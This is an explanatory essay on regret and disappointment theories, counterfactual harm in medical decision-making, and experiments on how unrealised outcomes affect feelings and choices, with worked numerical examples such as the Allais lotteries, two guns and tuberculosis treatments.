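Bradley and Stefánsson gave up independence but kept transitivity. Regret theory does roughly the reverse, because people who follow it ignore the tickets on which two lotteries pay the same, as separability requires, but their preferences can form a cycle, which violates transitivity. Theories of disappointment and of risk also keep transitivity and give up independence, and they don't compare a result with what the rejected option would have paid.

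### Comparing options ticket by ticket

Three versions of regret theory appeared in 1982, one by David Bell, one by Peter Fishburn, and one by Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden. Sugden (2015), in *The history of 'Regret Theory'*, recalls that he and Loomes learned of the other two only late in writing their own paper. Before they started, Loomes had asked him why economists treat transitivity as an axiom of rationality, and Sugden replied that he thought there was no real justification for it. Savage had once proposed minimising the largest possible regret, which was a consistent way to reason but could still lead to cycles of preference.

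Bell (1982), in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, suggested that expected utility theory may seem to fail because money alone doesn't fully describe an outcome. People might accept less money to avoid finding out that another option would have been better. He thought that including regret would improve predictions of what people choose and might also lead to better advice for them.

Suppose that lottery X pays x₁ on the first ticket, x₂ on the second and so on, that Y pays y₁, y₂ and so on for the same tickets, and that the tickets have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. In regret theory, X is at least as good as Y exactly when

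p₁ψ(x₁, y₁) + p₂ψ(x₂, y₂) + … ≥ 0.

The function ψ measures the advantage of getting x when the other option would have paid y. It is positive when x is better, zero when the two are the same, and changes sign when they swap places. If ψ(x, y) is just u(x) − u(y), the sum is the difference between two expected utilities. Regret theory differs from expected utility theory because it usually gives large gaps more than proportional weight. For prizes x > y > z, this means that

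ψ(x, z) > ψ(x, y) + ψ(y, z).

Bell's regret formula has this property. Subtracting its value for getting y and missing x from its value for getting x and missing y gives

ψ(x, y) = (x − y) + exp(λ(x − y)) − exp(−λ(x − y)).

With λ at 0.1, a gap of £10 counts as 12.35 and a gap of £20 counts as 27.25, which is more than twice as much.

### A cycle among equal chances

Suppose one draw from three equally likely tickets decides all three of these lotteries.

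| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | £0 | £10 | £20 |
| Y | £10 | £20 | £0 |
| Z | £20 | £0 | £10 |

Each lottery offers the same three prizes with the same chances. X pays £10 less than Y on two tickets and £20 more on the third, so its score against Y is (27.25 − 12.35 − 12.35)/3, or 0.85. A person with these values therefore prefers X to Y. The same gaps occur between Y and Z and between Z and X, on different tickets, so she also prefers Y to Z and Z to X. In the earlier cycle, a person cared only about which lottery was more likely to pay more. Here she prefers each lottery to the next because it pays much more on one ticket, even though it pays less on the other two.

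Her preferences violate transitivity and therefore contraction consistency. They also violate stochastic dominance, the principle that a lottery is better if it improves the chance of reaching some sums without worsening the chance of reaching any other. She still prefers X when 50p is added to each of Y's prizes, because the single gap of £19.50 in X's favour counts as 26.39, while the two gaps of £10.50 against it total 26.02. But she would never choose a lottery that paid less on every ticket. Her preferences are also complete, asymmetric and separable. They are separable because a ticket on which both lotteries pay the same adds zero to the score.

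Sugden gives two reasons for thinking that such a person can be rational. First, most people recognise regret in themselves, and it doesn't seem irrational. Second, the person maximises the expected value of her experience, as decision theorists recommend, if that experience includes how she feels about what might have been. If ticket 3 comes up, she gets £20 from X whether she turned down Y or Z, but Y would have paid nothing and Z would have paid £10. In regret theory these can be different experiences, so X has no single value that she could use in both comparisons.

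Broome would have dealt with the same facts by treating "£20 instead of nothing" and "£20 instead of £10" as different outcomes, which would leave transitivity intact. Loomes and Sugden kept sums of money as the outcomes and rejected the axiom. Their approach has the advantage that ψ doesn't change from one choice to the next, so we can use a few choices to predict others.

The obvious objection is the money pump. In *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, Loomes and Sugden later extended the theory to choices among more than two actions. With this extension, a person with cyclic preferences over pairs doesn't keep swapping forever, and nobody can bankrupt her this way. This makes sense for X, Y and Z, because the table is symmetric and comparing each with both of the others gives her no reason to favour any of them. But the money pump argument needs only a small sure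 loss, so showing that she avoids bankruptcy doesn't fully answer it.

### Why transitive regret becomes expected utility

Could someone care about regret in this way and still have transitive preferences? The table of X, Y and Z shows why not. Replace £20, £10 and £0 with any three prizes x > y > z. Each of the three comparisons in the cycle then has the same score, one third of

ψ(x, z) − ψ(x, y) − ψ(y, z).

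If this is positive, the person prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. If it is negative, the cycle runs the other way. Transitive preferences therefore require it to be zero for all prizes, so that a large gap counts for as much as the smaller gaps that make it up do together. We can then define u(x) as ψ(x, £0), which gives ψ(x, y) = u(x) − u(y), so the person again maximises expected utility.

This proof relies on adding up the advantages ticket by ticket. In *Transitive regret*, Bikhchandani and Segal (2011) allowed a much wider class of rules for combining the advantages and their probabilities, as long as better chances of larger advantages improve the score. They showed that regret-based preferences that don't maximise expected utility must still be intransitive. The economist Giacomo Lanzani restated the result in 2022.

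The first step of the general proof is to show that a person with transitive regret preferences must be indifferent between lotteries that offer the same chances of the same prizes, such as X and Y. Chang and Liu (2024), in *Counterexamples to "Transitive Regret"*, found that this step didn't follow from the assumptions listed for it. They gave two counterexamples, both involving incomplete preferences. In one, a person never considers any lottery at least as good as another, or even as itself. Her preferences can't violate transitivity because she has no rankings to combine, but she isn't indifferent between X and Y. In the other, a person considers each lottery at least as good as itself but doesn't rank it against any other lottery.

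Bikhchandani and Segal, in *Errata*, replied that they had meant to assume completeness throughout, and specified which kinds of continuity and monotonicity they needed. They acknowledged that their version of continuity practically assumes the first step, because it depends only on each lottery's chances and so cannot distinguish X from Y. They added that a weaker version is enough, with a proof in a separate paper. The correction doesn't affect the simpler argument about Bell's formula, which doesn't use continuity.

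The result is still limited, because it requires transitivity for every way of matching the lotteries' prizes to the tickets. Someone who compares only lotteries drawn separately never faces the choices in the table of X, Y and Z.

### One draw or two

Regret theory predicts Allais's choices only if the lotteries in each pair are drawn separately. If one draw decides both, tickets 35–100 add nothing to the score, because both lotteries pay the same on them. The score for L1 against L2 is then

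0.01ψ(£0, £2400) + 0.33ψ(£2500, £2400),

and the score for L3 against L4 is exactly the same. Whatever ψ is, a person who prefers L2 to L1 must also prefer L4 to L3.

Drawing the lotteries separately doesn't affect the first choice, since L2 pays £2400 whatever happens. But it does affect the second, because L3 can now pay £2500 when L4 pays nothing. In Bell's formula with λ at 0.003, which suits these larger prizes, a gap of £100 counts as about 101, £2400 as 3739 and £2500 as 4308.

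| L3 pays | L4 pays | Probability | Contribution to L3's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| £2500 | £2400 | 0.1122 | 11.29 |
| £2500 | £0 | 0.2178 | 938.29 |
| £0 | £2400 | 0.2278 | −851.84 |
| £0 | £0 | 0.4422 | 0 |

L3's score is 97.74, so this person prefers it to L4. L1's score against L2 is 33.20 − 37.39 = −4.19, so she prefers L2. These are Allais's choices. If the same draw decided both L3 and L4, L3 would also score −4.19, and she would choose L4.

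By these numbers, regret affects the second choice more than the first. This doesn't fit the usual explanation, in which regret matters much less in the second choice. Without regret, L3 would lead L4 by 9, the difference in their average payouts. Regret increases the lead to 97.74, mostly because of the case in which L3 pays £2500 and L4 pays nothing. A person who follows Bell's formula chooses L3 because she is afraid of missing £2500.

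To explain Allais's choices by regret, we therefore also have to say how people think the lotteries are correlated. If people know only the probabilities, they may well think of two separate draws, as Koch and colleagues assume. If they can see the table of tickets, we have to claim that they ignore it, or that they regret something other than missing the prize the same ticket would have won in the other lottery. Bradley and Stefánsson make the second claim when they count losing a guarantee as bad in itself.

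Comparing separate draws prize by prize is also odd. Bikhchandani and Segal (2014), in *Transitive regret over statistically independent lotteries*, imagine a gambler who plays roulette instead of craps, bets on black and sees red come up. He is unlikely to compare his loss with each roll of the dice in a game he didn't play and probably didn't watch. He may just regret not playing craps. They therefore compare each result with the rejected lottery as a whole.

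With that change, transitive preferences need not maximise expected utility. One family of preferences that the change allows satisfies betweenness, which requires a mixture of two lotteries to rank between them. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan also study regret over separately drawn lotteries. They find that only one regret function makes their criterion transitive, and that the criterion resolves the Allais paradox if it also has a property they call super-additivity.

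Transitivity still restricts what a person can regret. If her preferences are transitive, she can regret passing up a good option, but Bikhchandani and Segal prove that her regret can depend on the rejected lottery only through its certainty equivalent, the sure sum she finds exactly as good. Suppose she is indifferent between £500 for certain and a small chance of winning thousands. If she turns down one of these for another lottery, her regret at any given outcome of that lottery must be the same whichever one she turned down.

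### Comparing a result with its own lottery

Disappointment theories compare a result with the other possible results of the same lottery, judging it against what the lottery led the person to expect. Bell published one in 1985, and Loomes and Sugden followed their regret paper with one in 1986. The earlier example in which winning nothing counts as losing half the lottery's average payout works this way.

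The economist Faruk Gul proposed another version in 1991, and Peter Wakker presented its formula at the same conference session as Sugden's talk. Gul's benchmark is the lottery's own certainty equivalent. Any prize below it is disappointing, and its probability is multiplied by 1 + β, where β is positive for someone who dislikes disappointment. The lottery's value is then the weighted average

V = (sum of weight × utility) / (sum of weights),

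in which the weight of an ordinary prize is its probability.

For someone who values each pound at one unit and has a β of 1, disappointing prizes count double. Winning nothing is the only disappointing outcome in Allais's lotteries. L1 is then worth 2409/1.01, or about 2385, which is less than the sure 2400 from L2. L3 is worth 825/1.67, or about 494, and L4 is worth 816/1.66, or about 492. This person therefore chooses L2 over L1 and L3 over L4, which is Allais's pattern, as does anyone with the same utilities and a β between about 0.4 and 4.

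V depends only on a lottery's own prizes and probabilities, so it is the same whether or not one draw decides both lotteries. Gul's theory therefore accounts for Allais's choices even when the tickets are shared. It also rules out cycles, because each lottery has a single value.

Ruling out cycles is a drawback if people have cyclic preferences. Wakker's example is a choice between a 97% chance of $4 and a 31% chance of $16. Most people choose the first but put a higher price on the second. Suppose someone finds the first gamble exactly as good as $3.80 and the second exactly as good as $4.50. If she prefers more money to less, transitivity requires her to choose the second. Wakker said in 2015 that regret theory and its successors were still the only tractable quantitative theories that could accommodate this pattern. Loomes and Sugden had used regret theory to explain it in 1983, although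 their explanation doesn't show that the pattern is rational.

### Weighing risk without regret

Lara Buchak's 2013 theory of risk-weighted expected utility explains Allais's choices without appealing to regret or disappointment. Her reason for it, as Stefánsson and Bradley report, is that two rational people can agree on how good each prize is and how likely it is but disagree about whether to accept the gamble, because they may have different views about how much risk is acceptable. In expected utility theory, such a disagreement has to come from different utilities or probabilities. Buchak adds a risk function, r, that can vary independently of both.

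To value a lottery, we put its prizes in order from the worst, x₁, to the best. We start with the utility of x₁ and add each possible improvement, weighted by r of the probability of doing at least that well:

u(x₁) + r(probability of at least x₂) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + …

The function r rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) is lower than p, the chance of doing better than the worst prize counts for less, so the person avoids risk. The economist John Quiggin's rank-dependent utility, from 1982, has the same mathematical form.

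Suppose r(p) is p to the power of 1.2 and each pound is worth one unit. L1 is then worth about 2398, L2 2400, L3 661 and L4 658, so L2 is preferred to L1 and L3 to L4, as in Allais's choices. In both cases, taking the riskier lottery means giving up a 1% chance of £2400 for a 33% chance of an extra £100. The extra £100 adds about 26.4 to the lottery's value in each case. Giving up the 1% chance reduces the lottery's value by 28.8 when the chance of winning falls from 100% to 99%, but by only 23.1 when it falls from 34% to 33%.

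This person violates independence, but her preferences are transitive and don't depend on shared tickets. She doesn't compare what she won with anything she might have won.

Stefánsson and Bradley object that a separate risk function makes attitudes to risk wholly distinct from a person's desires. In their view, someone who turns down a gamble because she hates exposure to chance is acting on a desire to avoid that exposure, rather than applying a special rule to her desires.

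The kidney case is harder for Buchak's theory to explain. Because r never exceeds 1, the toss can't be worth more than the better of its two outcomes. Gul's theory can't explain the hospital's preference either, since a weighted average can't be higher than the best prize.

Regret theory also fails here. The toss differs from giving the kidney to Ann outright only on tails, when Bob gets it instead, so the toss is better only if ψ(BOB, ANN) is positive. Likewise, the toss is better than giving the kidney to Bob outright only if ψ(ANN, BOB) is positive. But ψ changes sign when its two outcomes swap places, so these values can't both be positive.

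Bradley and Stefánsson count the kidney case as an advantage of their theory over Buchak's, because they regard the hospital's preference and Allais's as the same kind of preference. Buchak's defenders can reply that the preferences differ in kind, because a person choosing between L1 and L2 is deciding how much risk to take with her own money, whereas the hospital wants to treat two patients fairly. Buchak's defenders could then follow Broome and include fairness in the outcome, but defenders of expected utility can do the same.

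## Whether counterfactual utilities are coherent: the dispute in statistics and medicine

Statisticians are now having much the same argument about patients. Many people think that giving a patient a drug that kills them is worse than failing to save a patient who was dying anyway. To tell these deaths apart, we have to know what would have happened without the drug.

### A death caused and a death not prevented

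In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom die of the disease. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate, but Richens and colleagues say doctors systematically favour treatment 1 because it never kills anyone who would have lived without it.

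They measure harm against a default action, here no treatment. The harm to a patient is the utility she loses compared with the default, or zero if she loses nothing. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, expected harm is the probability that a patient dies after treatment but would have lived without it. This is 0 for treatment 1. For treatment 2 it is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, because half of the people it kills would have recovered on their own. Expected benefit, defined in the same way for gains, is 0.3 for treatment 1 and 0.4 for treatment 2.

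Benefit minus harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default, which here is 0.3 for both treatments. Someone who maximises expected utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm in return for an equal extra benefit. A harm-averse doctor instead subtracts λ times the expected harm from expected utility. If λ is 1, treatment 1 is worth 0.8 and treatment 2 is worth 0.7.

Giving "dies after treatment 2" a lower utility than "dies after treatment 1" avoids counterfactuals, but it works only while the drugs act as they do now. Suppose a later version of treatment 2 kills nobody, and the 20% who die are people the disease would have killed anyway. The lower utility would then penalize deaths the drug didn't cause. Richens and colleagues prove more generally that, if the patient's preferences depend enough on the outcome, maximizing any objective based only on the circumstances,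 the action and the outcome will lead to needless harm after some change in how the treatments work.

They also apply their measure to a model of the drug aripiprazole, fitted to trial data. A dose slightly below the most effective one reduces expected harm by 90% and the treatment's effect by only 2%.

### Two guns

In *Russian roulette*, Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024) test a rule of this kind, under which killing someone counts twice as much as saving someone. A person who has to play Russian roulette has a six-chamber gun with one chamber loaded, and could switch to a seven-chamber gun, also with one chamber loaded. The two spins are independent, so there are 42 equally likely cases.

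| What would happen | Cases out of 42 | Value of switching |
|---|---|---|
| Lives with either gun | 30 | 0 |
| Dies with either gun | 1 | 0 |
| Dies with the old gun, lives with the new | 6 | +0.5 |
| Lives with the old gun, dies with the new | 5 | −1 |

Switching is worth (6 × 0.5 − 5 × 1)/42 = −1/21, so the player should keep the old gun, even though it gives a 5/6 chance of survival and the new one gives 6/7. The same conclusion follows whenever a death caused counts more than 1.2 times as much as a life saved. A player who started with the seven-chamber gun would keep that one.

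The result also depends on the coupling. Suppose one random number decided both spins, so that the new gun killed only people the old one would have killed too. Switching would then save one person in 42 and harm nobody, so it would be worth 1/84, although neither gun's chance of killing has changed.

Gelman and Mikhaeil say that keeping the deadlier gun makes no sense. They don't want to abandon "do no harm" altogether, so they propose treating survival as random even for a given person and comparing that person's chances. Switching then raises everyone's chance of survival by 6/7 − 5/6 = 1/42 and is again worth 1/84.

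Gelman and Mikhaeil would keep the original rule for a case like a snakebite that is fatal without an antidote. The current antidote fails for the 1/6 of people with a certain genetic condition, and a new one fails for the 1/7 with a different, unrelated condition. The probabilities are the same as for the guns, but switching would kill particular people the old antidote would have saved. Some cases don't fit neatly into either type. For example, they imagine a company that will lose either the customers whose Social Security numbers are divisible by 6 or those whose numbers are divisible by 7. Who would leave is already fixed, but the two groups do not differ in any relevant way. Gelman and Mikhaeil conclude that the right way to handle a case depends on why one wanted the asymmetry.

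*Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) develops an account of counterfactuals that doesn't assume determinism. It agrees with Gelman and Mikhaeil that the outcomes of the two guns are independent on either reading.

Koch and colleagues object that there is more than one way to apply the rule to probabilities. If p is the chance of survival with the old gun and q the chance with the new one, we could also write the value of switching as 0.5(1 − p)q − p(1 − q). This matches the original rule when p and q are 0 or 1, but gives −1/21 for the two guns. They add that Gelman and Mikhaeil's version always favours the gun with the better chance of survival, so the asymmetry no longer affects the choice. The asymmetry could still matter if a treatment raised some patients' chances and lowered others'.

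### The same numbers in a courtroom

Koch and colleagues respond to the gun example by applying its numbers to a bail hearing. A judge can release an arrested person or impose cash bail, which may lead to detention. Of those released, 5/6 would not be rearrested before trial, compared with 6/7 of those given bail. If each person's outcomes under release and under bail are independent, bail prevents a rearrest in 6 of 42 cases and causes one in 5 of 42. The rule recommends release, which no longer looks absurd, since many people think the state should be more reluctant to cause harm by coercion than to miss a chance of preventing a crime. Koch and colleagues conclude that a utility function can suit one setting and not another.

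This is a fair point, but the judge can reach the same decision without counterfactuals. If a rearrest counts as a loss of 1 and bail as a fixed loss, release is better whenever the loss from bail exceeds 1/42. The rule also ignores the 30 people in 42 who would not be rearrested either way, for whom bail is most obviously a needless burden.

### Three treatments for tuberculosis

In *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) raise a different problem, using invented figures for patients with latent tuberculosis. The numbers in brackets rank the outcomes from worst to best.

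| Treatment | Worse result | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Death (1), 1/6 | Latent tuberculosis (4), 5/6 |
| Strong antibiotics | Extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2), 1/2 | Cure with side effects (5), 1/2 |
| Weak antibiotics | Multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (3), 5/6 | Cure without side effects (6), 1/6 |

Suppose a hospital adopts a new treatment if it would help at least as many patients as it would harm. Strong antibiotics cure half the patients, who all do better than they would have untreated. The rest do better only if they would otherwise have died, so between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients benefit overall. Weak antibiotics also help between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients compared with strong ones. The hospital therefore switches from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then to weak ones. But between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients do worse with weak antibiotics than with no treatment.

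Sawant and Stensrud attribute this to counting people without considering how much each gains or loses, so that escaping death counts the same as escaping side effects. Their example therefore doesn't affect Richens and colleagues' measure, which takes the size of the loss into account. If harm counts at least as much as benefit, a switch worth making never lowers expected utility, so a series of switches that each improve matters can't lead back to the start. The harm-averse doctor's problem is that she refuses a switch she should make, as in the case with the guns.

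Sawant and Stensrud instead recommend the concept of interventionist harm from *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2023). A treatment causes interventionist harm if, given what we know about the patient, it has a lower expected utility than the alternative. Sarvet and Stensrud argue that this is closer to modern medical ethics, under which doctors who impose a risk are judged by whether they took due care. A doctor may reasonably choose either of two equally effective treatments, even though each would kill some patients the other would have saved.

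Interventionist harm always gives a transitive ranking, but the ranking depends heavily on the utilities. If the six outcomes are worth 1 to 6, all three treatments tie at 3.5. If they are worth 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics come first, weak ones second and no treatment last. Changing these utilities to 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10 reverses the order. Sawant and Stensrud note that changing the utilities can produce any order of the three treatments, even if the order of the outcomes stays the same. The hospital therefore has to decide how much worse death is than latent tuberculosis, a decision it could avoid when it only counted patients. If only survival matters, this approach can't distinguish Richens and colleagues' treatments 1 and 2.

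### Where the axioms hold

Koch and colleagues reply that the complaints about coherence concern preferences over realised outcomes. Their own theory is about preferences between lotteries over full records, which include the decision, all the potential outcomes and the patient's known characteristics. Such preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if maximising some expected counterfactual utility would produce them. Koch and colleagues say this follows immediately from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which works for any kind of outcome.

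On this larger domain, they can also explain why most of Kahneman and Tversky's subjects took the sure $3000 in the first choice but the gamble on $4000 in the second. Using Bell's regret formula with λ at 0.003 and independent draws, the options in each pair have these values:

| Option | Value |
|---|---|
| $3000 for certain | 2985 |
| 80% chance of $4000 | 1580 |
| 20% chance of $4000 | −820 |
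| 25% chance of $3000 | −23,664 |

The values fit both choices. The last value is so low because there is a 15% chance of winning nothing when the other gamble would have paid $4000, which counts as a loss of about 163,000 in the formula. A person with these values would rather be offered nothing than a choice between the last two gambles. Lowering λ to 0.0025 removes this odd preference without changing either choice.

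With full records, these choices no longer violate independence. "Nothing, having chosen the gamble on $4000" and "nothing, having chosen the gamble on $3000" are different records, so the second pair of options is no longer the first pair mixed with the same third lottery.

This solution has the same weakness as redescription, which critics called trivial. Each record includes the decision, so two different options never share an outcome, and someone can rank two guns either way without violating any axiom. Koch and colleagues' explanation has some content because they use the same formula for both of Kahneman and Tversky's choices, but that restriction comes from Bell, not from the axioms.

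They also state the axiom that separates the two sides. It requires a person to be indifferent between two lotteries if both involve the same decision for the same kind of patient and give the same chances of each realised outcome, whatever the other decisions would have produced. Anyone who accepts this axiom along with the other four has a standard utility, which depends only on the decision, its actual outcome and the patient's characteristics. The axiom is close to what Bradley and Stefánsson call ethical actualism.

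The theorem also requires preferences between situations that a doctor can't choose between, such as giving a drug to people it would save and giving it to people it would kill. Choices of treatment within one population reveal much less about her utilities. If we added 100 to the value of every outcome for patients who would live with or without the drug, her choices within that population would stay the same.

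### From full records to ordinary choices

People choose between drugs or gambles, not between full records. Koch and colleagues therefore describe two ways to project counterfactual preferences onto realised outcomes.

In a menu-dependent projection, a person compares only the options on offer, and the utility function and coupling may change with the menu. Like regret theory, this projection can produce cyclic preferences, as with the three lotteries earlier and the tuberculosis treatments. Koch and colleagues reply that preferences among full records are not cyclic, because giving strong antibiotics instead of nothing and giving them instead of weak ones count as different records.

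In a context-dependent projection, a person uses one utility function and one coupling for a fixed list of options, including any that aren't available. Each option then has a single value, so preferences are transitive and satisfy contraction consistency. Koch and colleagues consider this the natural way to choose among the three tuberculosis treatments.

Suppose we score each treatment by the average number of the other two it beats, assuming independent outcomes. Giving nothing scores 40/36, strong antibiotics 36/36 and weak ones 32/36, so the hospital should give nothing. But if the weak antibiotics didn't exist, the hospital should give the strong ones, which beat giving nothing with probability 7/12.

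Independence can still fail for realised outcomes. In one of Koch and colleagues' examples, two lotteries have values of 3/4 and 5/8. A third lottery is a mixture of these two, so under independence it should rank between them, but its value is 1/2.

Koch and colleagues have answered the charge that anyone with a counterfactual utility must be inconsistent, since that person's preferences over full records can satisfy every axiom. But their defence doesn't solve the practical problem. A hospital that switches from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones and back to no treatment, has paid for three changes and left its patients with the same chances as before, even if each switch counts as a different record. The hospital can avoid the cycle with the context-dependent projection, but then its ranking of two treatments may depend on a third that it can't use.

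The theorem doesn't help with the guns either. A single choice between two guns can't be inconsistent, and keeping the old gun is wrong because the player is more likely to die. Koch and colleagues' best reply is that the utility function is wrong for that setting. In their view, it isn't a statistician's job to tell people which utility function to use.

In a May 2026 blog post on Koch and colleagues, Gelman wrote that he didn't see the appeal of counterfactual utilities and had never thought the decision-theoretic idea of regret made sense, though he did not dispute their results. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, go further and call the approach "dangerously misguided". They believe using it in practice will do real harm.

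### Only one outcome per patient

Even someone who accepts a counterfactual utility has to estimate its expected value, and nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. In a trial of either of Richens and colleagues' treatments, 80% of treated patients and 50% of untreated patients would survive. These figures are compatible with any expected harm from 0 to 0.2. We also need to know how the treatments work to determine that the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2.

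With the guns, we know that the two spins are independent. It is harder to judge whether a patient's outcomes with and without treatment are independent, because someone in good health may be more likely to do well either way. Sarvet and Stensrud, quoted by Koch and colleagues, object that using counterfactuals to set social policy "coerces conformity to an unverifiable metaphysics".

One response is to work out the range of values consistent with the data and choose the policy with the best worst case. This can be very cautious, and the range may not determine which treatment has the higher expected utility. For example, when strong antibiotics are compared with no treatment, the data don't determine which is better if harm counts between one and two times as much as benefit.

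Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl narrow the range by combining trials with data on patients who chose their own treatment. Koch and Imai's *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) describes Mueller and Pearl's example, in which a treatment has the same average effect on men and women but is safe for women and harmful for men. Sarvet and Stensrud's *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine – an alternative perspective"* (2024) replies that this comparison of the counterfactual and interventionist approaches is unfair, because Mueller and Pearl use the extra data only in the counterfactual analysis. Sarvet and Stensrud prove that, under Mueller and Pearl's minimal assumptions, the two approaches always agree about harm if both use the same data. The treatment a patient would have chosen can be useful information about her, and an interventionist can use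 it too.

Koch and Imai identify the counterfactual utilities that avoid the problem altogether. They assume that, among patients with the same known characteristics, who gets which treatment doesn't depend on their potential outcomes, and that each treatment has some chance of being used. The data then determine the difference in expected utility between any two policies if and only if the utility is additive. An additive utility is a sum of terms, each depending on the decision taken and on the potential outcome of just one decision. It can also include a term that is the same whatever the decision. Koch and colleagues show that having an additive utility amounts to caring about what the other decisions would have produced, but not about how the potential outcomes are correlated.

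With only two options, additivity removes the asymmetry that prompted the debate. In the guns example, the utility would be additive only if killing someone counted as much as saving someone, and then the player would switch. Koch and Imai prove that with two options, every additive utility ranks policies the same way as some standard utility. A doctor deciding whether to give a drug therefore can't rely on trial data alone if she gives more weight to deaths she causes than to deaths she fails to prevent. She would need to know more about the coupling, for instance that the drug never harms anyone.

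Additive utilities can do more when there are at least three options. In another of Koch and Imai's examples, a judge can release someone, supervise them or detain them until trial, and detention always prevents crime. Suppose the judge assigns a loss of 1 to a crime, 0.1 to supervision and 0.25 to detention, and adds 0.2 in regret for each more lenient option that would have prevented crime. If release prevents crime half the time and supervision does so 80% of the time, the expected losses are 0.5 for release, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.4 for supervision, and 0.25 + 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 0.51 for detention.

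The judge therefore chooses supervision and prefers release to detention. But if supervision works only half the time, the expected loss from detention falls to 0.45, and the judge prefers detention to release. Under a standard utility, the ranking of release and detention can't depend on how well supervision would have worked. Data can still determine this ranking, because it depends only on how often each option prevents crime. Data can't determine it if the judge also adds a penalty for releasing someone who commits a crime that supervision would have prevented, because the penalty depends on what the same person would have done under both release and supervision.

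## Whether people's judgments depend on what might have been

Koch and colleagues can reproduce both of Kahneman and Tversky's results with Bell's regret formula, but a formula with an adjustable λ might fit two choices even if the people choosing neither felt nor feared regret. To test for regret, psychologists have shown people the alternatives to a result and asked how they feel about it. Economists have counted how often people make Allais's choices and looked for signs that regret causes them. The evidence that unrealised outcomes affect feelings is much stronger than the evidence that regret explains Allais's choices.

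### The same win, felt differently

In *Decision Affect Theory*, Mellers, Schwartz and colleagues (1997) had 67 students play 50 gambles on a computer, each shown as a pie chart with a spinning pointer. Half the gambles could end in a win or nothing, and the other half in a loss or nothing. The students rated their feelings about each result from 50 (extremely elated) to −50 (extremely disappointed). They believed the results would determine their pay, but everyone got $6. They did not choose their gambles, so they could feel disappointment or relief but had no decision to regret.

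Winning $56.70 got an average rating of 46 when the chance of winning was 9%, but only 36 when it was 94%. An unexpected win of $5.40 felt better than an expected win of $9.70. The students were pleased to get nothing when they had avoided losing $56.70, and disappointed when they had missed winning that amount.

In a second experiment, 47 students played gambles in which both results were wins or losses. Their average ratings of winning or losing $8 depended on the other possible result:

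| Result | Could have lost $32 | Could have won $32 |
|---|---|---|
| Wins $8 | 26 | 0 |
| Loses $8 | 3 | −26 |

Losing $8 therefore felt slightly better when the alternative was a large loss than winning $8 did when the alternative was a large win.

Mellers and colleagues explain these ratings with a formula that adds the utility of the result to a comparison with the unrealised one. The comparison counts for more when the result was unlikely. In the second experiment, getting the better result added 29 × (1 − s) and getting the worse one subtracted 41 × (1 − s), where s is how probable the result seemed. Winning $8 had a utility of about 16.5, so at even odds the total was about 31 if the alternative was worse and −4 if it was better. Converted to the rating scale, these are about 23 and −2, close to the actual ratings of 26 and 0.

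About three days before or after this task, the same students also chose between pairs of the gambles. Mellers and colleagues predicted that they would pick the gamble with the higher expected feeling, the average of the feelings it might produce, weighted by how likely each seemed. These predictions correlated 0.89 with the students' choices, compared with 0.20 for predictions that students would avoid the worst possible feeling. Once Mellers and colleagues removed what expected utility already predicted, the correlation for expected feelings fell to 0.26.

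We can see from the formula why so little was left. Someone who has a probability s of getting the better result gains 29 × (1 − s) if she gets it, and loses 41 × s if she doesn't. On average, the comparison changes the gamble's value by

29s(1 − s) − 41s(1 − s) = −12s(1 − s).

This is never more than 3 points, on a scale where winning $32 is worth 32 points. If elation were as strong as disappointment, the two would cancel out, and a person who maximised expected feelings would also maximise expected utility. An unrealised result can therefore strongly affect how people feel while barely changing what they choose.

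Mellers and Yin (2023), in *Reference-Point Theory*, again estimate people's preferences from the feelings they report, this time for choices between a gamble and a sure thing. They assume that people use the less risky option as their reference point, so someone who gambles compares the result with the sure thing she turned down.

### Seeing what the other wheel paid

Regret requires a choice. Camille, Coricelli and colleagues (2004), in *The Involvement of the Orbitofrontal Cortex in the Experience of Regret*, asked people to choose between two wheels of fortune. Each wheel had two possible results, each a win or loss of 50 or 200 French francs, and the size of each sector showed its probability. In some rounds people saw only the result of the wheel they chose, while in others they also saw the result of the wheel they had rejected.

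The 18 healthy volunteers felt bad about losing 50 francs when the other wheel won 200, but roughly neutral when it lost 200. Even winning 50 could make them unhappy if the other wheel paid more. Missing out on 200 francs felt worse when the wheel they had rejected would have paid it (regret) than when it was the other possible result on the wheel they had chosen (disappointment).

Camille and colleagues also tested five patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the brain just above the eyes. These patients preferred winning to losing and showed weak signs of disappointment, but the rejected wheel's result made no difference to their ratings. The experimenter checked throughout that they had noticed both results. Three patients with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes reacted much as the healthy volunteers did.

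Camille and colleagues conclude that healthy people also choose so as to avoid regret, but their evidence for this is weaker. They compare the largest amount a person could miss by choosing each wheel. If the first wheel pays x₁ or y₁ and the second pays x₂ or y₂, with the better result first, their measure of the regret avoided by choosing the first wheel is

|y₂ − x₁| − |y₁ − x₂|.

In their statistical model, each extra 100 francs on this measure more than doubled the odds that a healthy volunteer would choose the first wheel, the same effect as about 31 extra francs of expected value. The measure had no significant effect on the patients' choices, and anticipated disappointment had no significant effect on the choices of either group.

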